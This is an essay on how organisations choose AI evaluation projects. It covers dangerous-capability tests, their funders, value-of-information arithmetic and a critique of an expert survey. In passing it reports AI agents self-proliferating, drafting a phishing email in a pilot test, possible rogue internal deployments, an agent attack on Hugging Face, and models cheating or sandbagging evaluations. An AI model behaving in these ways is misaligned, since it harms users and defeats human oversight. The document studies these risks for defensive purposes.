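# Choosing research projects in AI evaluation, and the constraints on dangerous-capability tests

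## What dangerous-capability tests are and who decides which ones get built

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as aiding weapons development or carrying out a cyberattack. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests on the most advanced models, often shortly before a company releases one. The results inform decisions about release and safeguards. Few people know how to build a good test, and those people could also improve testing methods, inspect a company or advise a regulator. Their employers therefore have to choose which of these projects they work on.

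Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) set out an early framework for dangerous-capability testing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They defined "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Under their framework, testers must find out what a model can do and, separately, whether it tends to do it. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, persuasion, self-proliferation (a model escaping its environment and running copies of itself elsewhere) and weapons acquisition, which includes giving someone workable instructions for a biological weapon. They also proposed, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses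 it or that it misbehaves by itself. The rule puts capability first because a model that cannot help make a weapon is no use to a terrorist, even if its safeguards fail.

### The terms, on one example

Before testing whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, someone has to write a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how the harm would come about. In this case, a person with no laboratory training chooses an organism, obtains materials, attempts the bench work, gets stuck, asks the model for help and eventually has something that can spread disease. The tester needs these steps to see where the model's help would matter. If novices fail mostly at the bench, questions from a virology textbook test the wrong step. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the threat models common among major developers include biological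 weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, defined the terms used in testing in a call for proposals in early 2025. A task is a single problem, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. A benchmark is a standard, reusable set of tasks, which its makers may keep partly private. A test is the measurement of a model on such tasks, either in general or on one occasion. Evaluation is the whole process of choosing the tasks, setting the conditions, scoring the answers and reporting the result. Two teams can therefore run the same benchmark but carry out quite different evaluations, if one gives the model a search engine and ten attempts and the other gives it neither.

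A benchmark seldom covers a whole threat model. LAB-Bench includes biology tasks such as designing protocols, reading tables and figures, and working through multi-step cloning scenarios. Open Philanthropy pointed out that it does not directly test whether a model can help with biology research from start to finish. A high score would be evidence about only some of the novice's steps.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires some action. For the pathogen question, the threshold might be that the model gives a novice a substantially better chance of success than an internet search would. Developers publish their thresholds in frontier safety policies. A promise to act when a model reaches a threshold is called an if-then commitment.

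Developers set different thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a case from April 2026 in which two models attempted the same simulated network attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model "High" under its policy, added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in tests by a British government institute, but the result triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks.

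### Where the practice came from

The first organisation to specialise in this work began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the team in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Under the name ARC Evals, the team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release and published an account of the tests in March 2023.

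Later that year the team described its methods in its first public report, announced in *ARC Evals new report*. It had built four agents (models connected to tools that let them act on a computer) and given them 12 tasks related to acquiring resources and copying themselves. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one task an agent had to obtain a person's university login with a phishing email. The "victim" was a student volunteer, and the team let no email leave the organisation. The agent drafted the email and part of a fake login page but made crucial errors. The team called the study a pilot and said its agents probably did not show everything the models could do.

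In September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it would leave ARC. That month it also set out the idea of responsible scaling policies, the forerunners of today's frontier safety policies. On December 4 it became a separate nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), according to METR's *Updates*. By then its early tests had come to be seen as audits. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* rejects that description. It says that the work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, without meaningful oversight, and that METR's first priority was the science of evaluation.

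### Who builds the tests and who pays

A dangerous-capability test gets built when a group with the right staff wants to build it and someone is willing to pay. Often a developer also has to cooperate. No central body assigns the work.

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. METR's *Why donate?* presents a wide range of independent donors as the guarantee of the organisation's trustworthiness.

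Critics have questioned that guarantee. In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a Substack author, alleged that Anthropic shares connected with Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund METR through the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the allegation without evaluating it. Moskovitz has said that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears on METR's public list of supporters, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, so this doesn't disprove the allegation. Even if Bass has traced the money correctly, that would show a possible conflict of interest but not that METR's assessments are biased.

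Other independent groups specialise in other areas. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. SecureBio, an American nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, builds biology tests. It works on the pathogen question much more than METR, whose research has mostly concerned what agents can do on a computer. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) campaigns for independent audits. Its founder is Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies; METR refuses such donations.

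Taxpayers pay for the government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Security Management, *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*). It tests models itself, gives money to METR, and maintains Inspect, a free software framework that many outside testers use. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department of Commerce.

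Developers fund their own teams to build tests. Shevlane and colleagues considered these teams irreplaceable because internal researchers know a model's design and can get deeper access than outsiders. To measure manipulation, for example, Google DeepMind built a game called Make-me-say, in which a model must steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. But a company has reason to play down the risks of its own product. Contractors and people who submit work for bounties also contribute. In December 2023, METR offered a bounty for ideas, specifications and finished tasks for testing agents.

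Funders influence which tests get built earlier than anyone else. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered grants of $0.2 million to $5 million over six months to two years for harder benchmarks, the science of evaluation and better access for outside testers. The benchmarks had to concern AI agents, and the call named four areas of particular interest: AI research and development, adapting to hostile environments, undermining human oversight, and cyber-offence. Biology was not among them, but a team could still propose a pathogen benchmark if it supported the proposal with a specific threat model.

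Such preferences can influence how governments later test AI models. The British and American institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release using benchmarks funded through an earlier call, in November 2023.

Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face in 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the grant to Redwood at $36 million and reported that the next wave of such funding depends on two stock-market listings. The budget for scrutinising AI companies therefore depends partly on what investors will pay for them.

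### The projects that compete for the same people

An organisation that took up the pathogen question could write a new test, such as a set of laboratory problems hard enough to distinguish a useful assistant from a useless one. METR and the research group Epoch AI created a similarly new test for software, MirrorCode, in which an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), by mid-2026 agents were completing some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks.

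The organisation could instead research testing itself, without changing the tests. It might measure how much a model's biology score rises when it has better tools, or whether a cheap quiz predicts the result of a costly laboratory exercise. One example from METR is MALT, a dataset of model behaviour that undermines evaluations, such as cheating or deliberate underperformance. This research doesn't assess any particular model, but every later evaluation can use it.

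Another option is to run existing tests on a particular model. METR lists 15 such evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. The three with no company involvement were all of Chinese models that their developers had published for download.

An uplift study comes closest to answering the original question. Researchers give one group of novices an AI model and another group ordinary resources, set both the same relevant but harmless laboratory work, and compare how they do. The control group makes the study expensive, but it lets researchers estimate how much the model helped. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools. The workers reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, though METR warned of reasons to doubt the size of the effect. People judge their own gains badly, and a survey has no control group to check their estimates against.

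Assessments of whole companies are newer. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored them. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR argues that periodic checks of a company are much more promising than checks of one model at its public release for addressing the risk that models act against their developers' wishes. METR is assessing its own product, but its reasoning has some force, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and a check at release comes too late for that period.

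Finally, the same experts write standards and advise governments. METR has compared the frontier safety policies of twelve companies, commented on drafts from American agencies and testified to the US Senate. The UK institute houses the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that recommends threat modelling and capability evaluation, among other measures (IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*). For the pathogen question, these experts would help decide what score should count as too dangerous and what a company must do if its model reaches that score.

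Most organisations do several of these things at once. In late 2025 METR divided its work into risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). All three drew on one small staff.

### What is scarce

METR is short of people. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Business Standard reported that it had around 35 staff and advertised salaries of up to $503,000, and cited Barnes as saying that the problem was talent rather than money. METR says it has hired well, so qualified researchers exist, but there are too few for the work on offer. Smaller groups still run short of money. When AVERI launched, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14.

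The need for domain experts is a separate bottleneck, because a machine-learning engineer cannot write a realistic virology problem or tell whether a model's answer to one would work. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that challenge world-class specialists and take them days or more. It also wanted professionals and novices to attempt the tasks for comparison where relevant to the threat model. Each such task takes one expert's time to write and a second expert's time to attempt.

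Developers also mostly grant or refuse access to their models as they like. "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts," Brundage said of the companies. When they do grant access, it may come late. Open Philanthropy observed that limited time and access lead to rushed and uncertain results, and Shevlane and colleagues had already suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum period for evaluation before release. A team that receives a model just before launch can run only the tests that already exist, so the dangers it can check for depend on which tests people chose to build months earlier.

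## The expected value of an evaluation project

A team choosing which test to build has to guess at a release decision that a developer will make months later. The test improves that decision only if its result could change what the developer does. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information, which is how much learning a result before deciding is expected to improve the decision.

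*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as the amount by which it would reduce expected loss if the person receiving it made the best possible use of it. For an evaluation, this is the lowest expected loss the decision-maker can achieve without the result, minus the lowest they can achieve with it, averaged over the possible results. If the decision-maker would do the same thing after every possible result, the value is zero.

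In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove a version of this for a company that evaluates an AI agent it has already deployed. If the company cannot repair the agent, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, it gains nothing from the evaluation, however many samples it collects. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises test builders to start with the decision a test should inform and design the test around it.

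### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has trained a model that might be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. The probability that the model is dangerous in this way is 0.1. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards leads to a loss of 100, in arbitrary units. Adding safeguards leads to a loss of 20 in the same units, but completely prevents the loss of 100.

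Without a test, release has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, while safeguards cost 20 for certain. The developer should release.

Suppose the developer also has a test that detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous. The test would flag 80 of those and 90 of the safe models, so a flagged model has a 47% chance of being dangerous. The expected loss from releasing it is 47, so safeguards, at 20, are now the better choice. The developer loses 20 on each of the 170 flagged models (3,400 in total) and 100 on each of the 20 dangerous models that the test missed (2,000 in total). Together that is 5,400, or 5.4 per model. Without the test the expected loss was 10 per model, so the test is worth 4.6 per model.

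If the test detects only 40% of dangerous models, the expected loss is 8.6 and the test is worth 1.4. Halving the detection rate removes more than two-thirds of the test's value because the loss from false alarms stays the same. The detection rate depends on the test questions and on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability.

When release is the default, a formula gives the same figures. The test is worth

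p·d·(L − C) − (1 − p)·f·C,

or zero if that number is negative. Here p is the probability that the model is dangerous, d the detection rate, L the loss, C the cost of safeguards and f the rate of false alarms. The part before the minus sign is the saving from correct alarms. The part after it is the waste of safeguards on safe models.

With a perfect test, the only remaining cost would be safeguards for the dangerous models, an expected 2, so the test would be worth 8. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for choosing which commercial AI projects to try out, treats the value of perfect information only as an upper bound. Its funding rule compares a pilot's cost with the value of what that specific experiment could teach. A team building tests can still use the upper bound to quickly rule out any project that would cost more than 8, because the cost would exceed the most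 the project could be worth in this decision.

### Size of the risk, scientific interest and prestige

People often argue for a test by pointing to the size of the risk. The table uses the better test and all the costs from the example, and varies only the probability that the model is dangerous.

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test | Value of the test |
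|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Release | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Release | 10 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | Either | 20 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | Safeguards | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.6 | Safeguards | 20 | 20 | 0 |

At a probability of 0.01, the test flags 8 dangerous models and 99 safe ones out of every 1,000, so a flagged model has only about a 7.5% chance of being dangerous. The expected loss from releasing it is 7.5, less than the 20 that safeguards cost, so the developer releases the model whatever the test finds. At a probability of 0.6, a model that passes the test still has a 25% chance of being dangerous, so the developer adds safeguards whatever the test finds. Testing this model is therefore worth nothing, even though it is the most dangerous in the table. The test is worth most when the developer is undecided between releasing the model as it is and adding safeguards.

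A project's scientific interest is also separate from its expected value. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) states that "value is decision-change, not truth". The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, instead uses "value of information" for the expected change in someone's beliefs. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. They looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would shift participants' estimates of that risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that models could replicate themselves and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of worried and sceptical participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

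Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an informative question with a person who puts the risk at 25% and would move to 6.2% after one answer and 29.7% after the other. Even a change this large improves a decision only if someone would act differently at 6% than at 30%. One of the sceptics in the project thought that even a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. A government that agreed with this sceptic would learn a good deal from the answer but keep the same policy.

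A well-known benchmark can be uninformative simply because everyone already expects the result. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029, then revised their estimates for various hypothetical test results. Both groups agreed that they would learn little from above-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, because many expected models to reach such scores by 2027 anyway. Hypothetical success on open-ended, month-long projects raised the superforecasters' median estimate from 8% to 18%, but the experts' only from 20% to 20.5%.

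Popularity is a poor guide too, at least among forecasting questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people, most of them AI experts, about which events would change their minds on AI risk, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times more informative than the AI questions that drew the most participants on two forecasting platforms. However, only eight forecasters rated the questions, and they had to judge very small probabilities quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* similarly reports that in the earlier project, much-discussed topics such as near-term economic effects mattered little to the disagreement. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for benchmarks.

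### From the value of a test to the value of a project

A funded evaluation project may never produce a working test, so the funder's estimate of its expected value needs to include several factors besides the value of the finished test.

The better test flags 17% of models, and each flag that leads to safeguards saves 27 on average (the expected loss of 47 from release, minus 20 for the safeguards). If the developer acts on only 30% of positive results, the expected saving is 0.17 × 0.3 × 27, or about 1.4. The saving also depends on whether the project succeeds, which *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes is difficult to predict for safety research. If the team has a 60% chance of finishing the test in time, the expected saving falls to 0.83. If there is also a 50% chance that another group would have built an equally good test, it falls to 0.41. The project's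 expected value is this saving minus its cost and any harm it does.

These adjustments can easily reverse a ranking. A project to build a valuable biology test may be worth almost nothing if six groups are already building that test. Reuse raises a project's value, because a test that stays informative for five releases can be useful five times, while its builders do most of the work only once. Results also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews and estimated that, about five weeks after the agent's last evaluation, the company could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest software update had taken place. The estimate rests on 14 batches of ratings, and the true figure could be anywhere from one to 21 weeks.

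An evaluation project takes people away from other work, in addition to spending money on salaries and computing. Where qualified people are scarcer than money, the main loss is whatever else they would have built.

Enthusiasts for an evaluation project are most likely to forget the harm it could do. A dangerous-capability test could teach an attacker something, cause damage while it runs, or give false reassurance. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who receives advice from an AI system and then decides how much further checking to pay for. The advice can make the final decision worse by making further checks look less worthwhile. Similarly, a developer whose model fails a cheap biology quiz might skip the laboratory study that would have found the danger. To count that harm, an estimate of the quiz's value has to compare it with what the developer would have done otherwise,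 which may have been a better test.

### Improving the test or improving the response

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that other priorities may override accurate test results, and the developer in the example has a reason to let this happen. The example has so far counted the whole loss of 100, but most victims of a pathogen would be outside the company. If the developer expects to bear only 10 of the 100, safeguards costing 20 are never worthwhile for it, even when it knows the model is dangerous. The test is then valuable to the public but not to the developer, which has to act on the result.

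Suppose the developer acts on a positive result 30% of the time and otherwise releases the model without safeguards. An evaluation organisation has the weaker test and the resources for only one of two projects. It could raise the detection rate from 40% to 80%, or it could work on standards and commitments that raise the share of positive results the developer acts on from 30% to 90%. The expected savings per model are as follows.

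| | Developer acts 30% of the time | Developer acts 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Test detects 40% of dangerous models | 0.42 | 1.26 |
| Test detects 80% of dangerous models | 1.38 | 4.14 |

The better test gains 0.96 and the better response gains 0.84, so at equal cost the organisation should build the test. Doing both gains 3.72, about twice their sum, because the value of the test is multiplied by the rate of action. Completing either project roughly triples the value of the other. Two organisations that each take one project could therefore achieve more than either would predict from its own estimate.

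The ranking of 0.96 over 0.84 is fragile, however. The work on standards comes out ahead if the developer currently acts on fewer than about 27% of positive results, and a handful of releases is too few to distinguish a rate of 27% from one of 30%. When estimates are this close, staff skills or a chance to influence a pending law can reasonably decide between the projects.

Zhang and Esposito show that a greater ability to respond does not always make testing more valuable. A company that can repair every fault at no cost will repair them all, so it has no need to find out which ones are real. Likewise, a project that makes safeguards very cheap is a substitute for testing. For the developer who always acts on the better test, cutting the cost of safeguards from 20 to 10 raises the value of the test from 4.6 to 6.3, because each correct alarm saves more. Cutting it further, to 5, lowers the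 value to 2.15, because the developer would then do best to put safeguards on every model even without a test.

Zhang and Esposito also suggest a way to tell which input is scarcer without estimating any probabilities. If findings pile up before anyone acts on them, the response is the bottleneck. If people act on each finding as it arrives, more information would help. At the company they studied, evaluation results came in every two weeks, but the production software changed only three times in five months. They took this as a sign that repair was the scarcer input, though bundling changes into a few releases would have produced the same pattern.

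### Objections to the estimates

The most obvious objection is that the inputs are guesses. In the worked example, lowering the probability of danger from 0.1 to 0.03 is enough to make the better test worthless, and experts disagree by far more than that. The two groups in the Rosenberg project ended with median estimates of 0.12% and 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. In METR's pilot, participants differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. Experience doesn't easily correct such guesses, because we can't observe what would have followed from a different result or decision. *CruxBench* (2026), which scores language models on how informative their forecasting questions are, has data on what people believed after learning the actual answer, but not on what they would have believed after the other answer. A developer that adds safeguards after a positive result never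 finds out how much harm release without them would have caused.

An organisation still has reason to use numbers. It has to choose a project anyway, and choosing a hard biology test over a study of company safeguards already implies a view about detection and response. Writing that view down lets a colleague challenge a specific part of it. The numbers are also more useful for working out when a project is worthwhile than for predicting its value. In the example, the better test adds 3.2 per model if the developer always acts. If it costs 0.5 per model to build and run, it covers its cost as long as the developer acts on at least 16% of positive results. People who know the developer can more easily judge whether the true rate is above 16% than estimate it exactly.

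Very small probabilities are harder to handle. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance, within a decade, of technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent investigation and precautions. The worked example partly supports this, since a test that is worth nothing at a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 100 is worth almost 6 if the loss is 1,000. But the same arithmetic gives the test a positive value however small the probability is, provided that the loss is large enough. With a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million, the test is again worth about 6, but if the true chance is one in ten million, it is worth nothing. No evidence could distinguish these two probabilities, so an estimate that depends on the difference mostly reflects the number someone chose. A sensible response is to ask for a threat model that breaks the tiny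 probability into steps, some of which people can test, and to distrust any ranking that reverses when the probability changes by a factor of ten.

The method also has trouble with benefits that are hard to trace to a particular decision. A test may help the public understand what models can do, or train researchers who go on to build better tests. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne describes evaluations as a way of steering scarce researchers and grants towards the most serious threats. The value of information covers all of this in principle, since each grant and career move is a decision, but no one can list all those decisions.

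The value of being ready for later political will is easier to include. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a new law will soon raise the developer's rate of action from 30% to 90%. The expected rate is then 45%, and the better test gains 1.44 instead of 0.96. The extra value depends on having the test ready when the law takes effect, so it favours tests that take years to build over those that a team could put together in a month.

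Wider benefits can be used to justify any project, and a project's wider effects can also be harmful. Some researchers defend alarming demonstrations built on weak tests because these attract money and talent. Mayne expects such demonstrations to bring in more resources than they misdirect, but opposes them because they damage the field's credibility, the new money tends to stay with the threat demonstrated, and poor tests make progress harder to measure. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* recommends against a pilot if the information it provides is worth less than it costs, unless its supporters name an independent reason for it. An evaluation organisation could likewise require a project's backers to say who would learn what, or which skills the staff would gain.

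### What researchers have published

There are very few published estimates of the value of dangerous-capability tests. No well-known estimate covers every step from the cost of building such a test to the loss it would prevent, though several works cover some of the steps.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a set of tests that tracks a rising level of danger. Each level has a detection rate, and testers estimate the danger as the highest level at which any test has found something. In one example with illustrative numbers, a set of tests with a low but even detection rate misses the crossing of a danger threshold just under 10% of the time. If detection drops off soon after the threshold because nobody had the resources to build harder tests, the chance of missing the crossing rises to 40%. The paper describes the value of information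 about future dangerous capabilities as large but does not calculate it. Calculating it would require estimates of the loss from a missed crossing and the chance that someone acts on a detected one.

Their model also leaves out false positives, which makes testing look better than it is. In the worked example, removing false alarms raises the value of the better test from 4.6 to 6.4, or from 0 to 0.64 when the probability is 0.01.

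Zhang and Esposito come closer to a full calculation, though for a commercial product with no catastrophic risk. The interviewing company paid its raters $7,806 a month. By September 2026 it was receiving 428 fewer interview-related complaints a month than expected from its earlier ratio of complaints. Assuming each complaint costs $100 to handle, the programme pays for itself if it caused at least 18% of that reduction. Zhang and Esposito do not claim that it did, because the company evaluated the whole deployment, leaving no unevaluated part for comparison. The reduction is also much smaller when averaged over the summer, and the cost excludes the engineers' time. An evaluation organisation would find the calculation much harder to copy because catastrophes, unlike complaints, are too rare to count.

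### A procedure to borrow from science funding

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation in Washington, developed a procedure for estimating the expected value of research proposals, building on work by the economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan. *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (Wu and Dworkin, 2023) describes the procedure and a pilot on life science proposals, run with the forecasting platform Metaculus.

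Someone first defines the outcomes a project might produce, precisely enough that a panel could later say whether each one happened. For each outcome, reviewers then answer four questions:

1. How likely is the outcome if the project gets the money?
2. How likely is it if the project does not?
3. How large would its scientific impact be?
4. How large would its social impact be?

A project's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its value. The funder's contribution is the expected utility with funding minus the expected utility without it. After the project ends, the organisers compare the reviewers' forecasts with what happened, which gives reviewers a reason to be careful and shows which of them tend to be overconfident.

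Reviewers can also split the probability of success into the chance that the outcome is possible and the chance that the proposed method would achieve it. This is useful for research on evaluation methods, where a team might propose a cheap quiz to predict how well a model helps a novice in the laboratory. The project could fail because no cheap quiz can predict this or because the team's quiz doesn't, and reviewers need different experts to judge each risk.

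Wu and Dworkin's pilot dropped the question of what would happen without funding, because universities and companies were unlikely to take up the projects it dealt with. An evaluation organisation would need to keep that question, because several groups build AI tests. The outcomes should include a decision as well as a product, for example that a developer has restricted a release by a given date and cited the test as a reason. The pilot also left out the value of failed projects, to save reviewers' time, but a well-documented failure could spare another team the same year of work.

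Some of the formulas also need correcting. When two outcomes can both happen, the expected utility is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability, but the simplified formula in the web version of the article also subtracts a term for the overlap. When milestones build on one another, each should count only for the value it adds to the one before, but the printed formula adds the earlier value instead of subtracting it. The article also describes a narrow range of estimates as a sign of high uncertainty, when it indicates low uncertainty.

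A more serious problem is that the impact scale can lead reviewers to undervalue risky projects. Reviewers score impact from 1 to 10, and each extra point stands for a doubling, because a few projects have far more impact than the rest. But the formula for combining the scientific and social scores takes a logarithm, which turns the result back into a score of 1 to 10. Suppose a risky project has a 10% chance of an outcome scoring 10, and a safe project is certain to score 5. If reviewers multiply the probabilities by the scores, the risky project gets 1 and the safe one gets 5. If they convert the scores back into impact first, the risky project gets about 102 and the safe one gets 32. An organisation that believes in the doubling scale should convert the scores before multiplying, or the procedure will favour cautious projects, which its designers were trying to avoid.

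## How experts and funders rank projects

In Wu and Dworkin's procedure, reviewers make several estimates for every outcome of every proposal. Funders can work faster by asking experts which kinds of research look most promising, or by publishing requirements and rejecting proposals that miss any.

### The 2025 expert survey

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranks areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. The team, working for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, many of whom had published in those areas. Fifty-three answered between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025. Each respondent chose the topics they knew and rated the areas within them, so each area received an average of 5.2 assessments.

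Respondents said how far they agreed with two statements about an area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or an economic impact above $10 billion.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra, targeted investment over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress on the area's problems.

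An area's "promise" is its mean importance multiplied by its mean tractability, so the maximum is 25. These five areas scored highest, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
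| Testing for persuasion, deception, scheming and awareness of being an AI under test | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Tools for monitoring what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

O'Brien and colleagues report that six of the top ten areas concern better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and conclude that such evaluations receive too little funding for their importance. One of the six, metrics for groups of interacting agents, fits only a broad reading of "dangerous capability", but the other five are still half of the list.

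The survey deliberately left out policy and governance, so it can't help an organisation choose between a better test and work on standards, the choice in the earlier worked example. Its threshold for severe harm is also far below the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind, so an area could score well for preventing accidents much smaller than a catastrophe.

### How well the ranking holds up

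Only three people rated the importance of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations. Their whole-number ratings averaged 4.67, so two people must have answered 5 and one 4. If the person who answered 4 had answered 3 ("neutral") instead, the area would have scored 4.33 × 4.33, or 18.8, and dropped from second place to fifth. With an answer of 5, it would have scored 21.7 and come first.

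Areas with few raters also tend to rank near the top or bottom of the list. Eight areas had only three importance ratings each, and they ranked 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th out of 76. An average of three ratings varies much more than an average of fifteen, so small groups tend to produce extreme scores even when the areas are equally important. Some of the gap between top and bottom is probably real, since the lowest-ranked areas were mostly theories of why neural networks learn, which seem remote from preventing an attack. Still, the survey gives little reason to prefer the first-ranked area to the sixth.

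Detecting hidden capabilities, including sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance on a test), ranked sixth. Sixteen people rated it, more than rated any other area in the top ten, and they agreed closely. Evaluation methods and metrics ranked 14th, with about as many raters and similar agreement. A funder who trusted only areas with many raters and close agreement would still support evaluation, but would favour better methods over tests for particular weapons.

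Another 29 areas have no rank because two people at most rated their importance or their tractability. They include auditing and the evaluation of automated AI research and development (R&D), which tests whether a model can do an AI researcher's job. Anyone who reads only the ranked list could mistake these areas' absence for a low score.

The raters were mostly judging their own fields. Someone who builds biology tests is well placed to say whether $10 million would improve them, but might also receive some of the money. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check for favouritism. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a strong signal, but people tend to see their own work as important and tractable. Still, expertise in a field didn't always bring enthusiasm for it. The ten people who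 rated the training of models on feedback from other models gave it only 3.1 for importance and 2.8 for tractability. Different people rated different areas, so an area could also rank below another because its raters were stricter.

Multiplying the importance and tractability scores assumes that "strongly agree" is worth exactly 1.25 times as much as "agree", but the survey only establishes that it is worth more. Suppose one area scores 5 for importance and 3 for tractability, and another scores 4 for both. The second area ranks higher, by 16 to 15. If "strongly agree" counted as 6 instead of 5, the same answers would put the first area ahead by 18 to 16. Wu and Dworkin, by contrast, state what a point on their impact scale is worth.

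The scale also causes a problem because its lowest rating is 1, not 0. If everyone gave an area 5 for importance but strongly disagreed that money would help, it would score 5 × 1 = 5, which is higher than the last-place area's 4.67. In an expected-value estimate, a project with no chance of success is worth nothing.

The ranking also depends heavily on the $10 million figure. Raters gave access control (limiting who can reach a model and its inner workings) 4.75 for importance, the same as evaluations of deception, but only 2.75 for tractability, so it ranked 44th. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such areas need larger and longer programmes. A government with $200 million to spend might reasonably put access control near the top.

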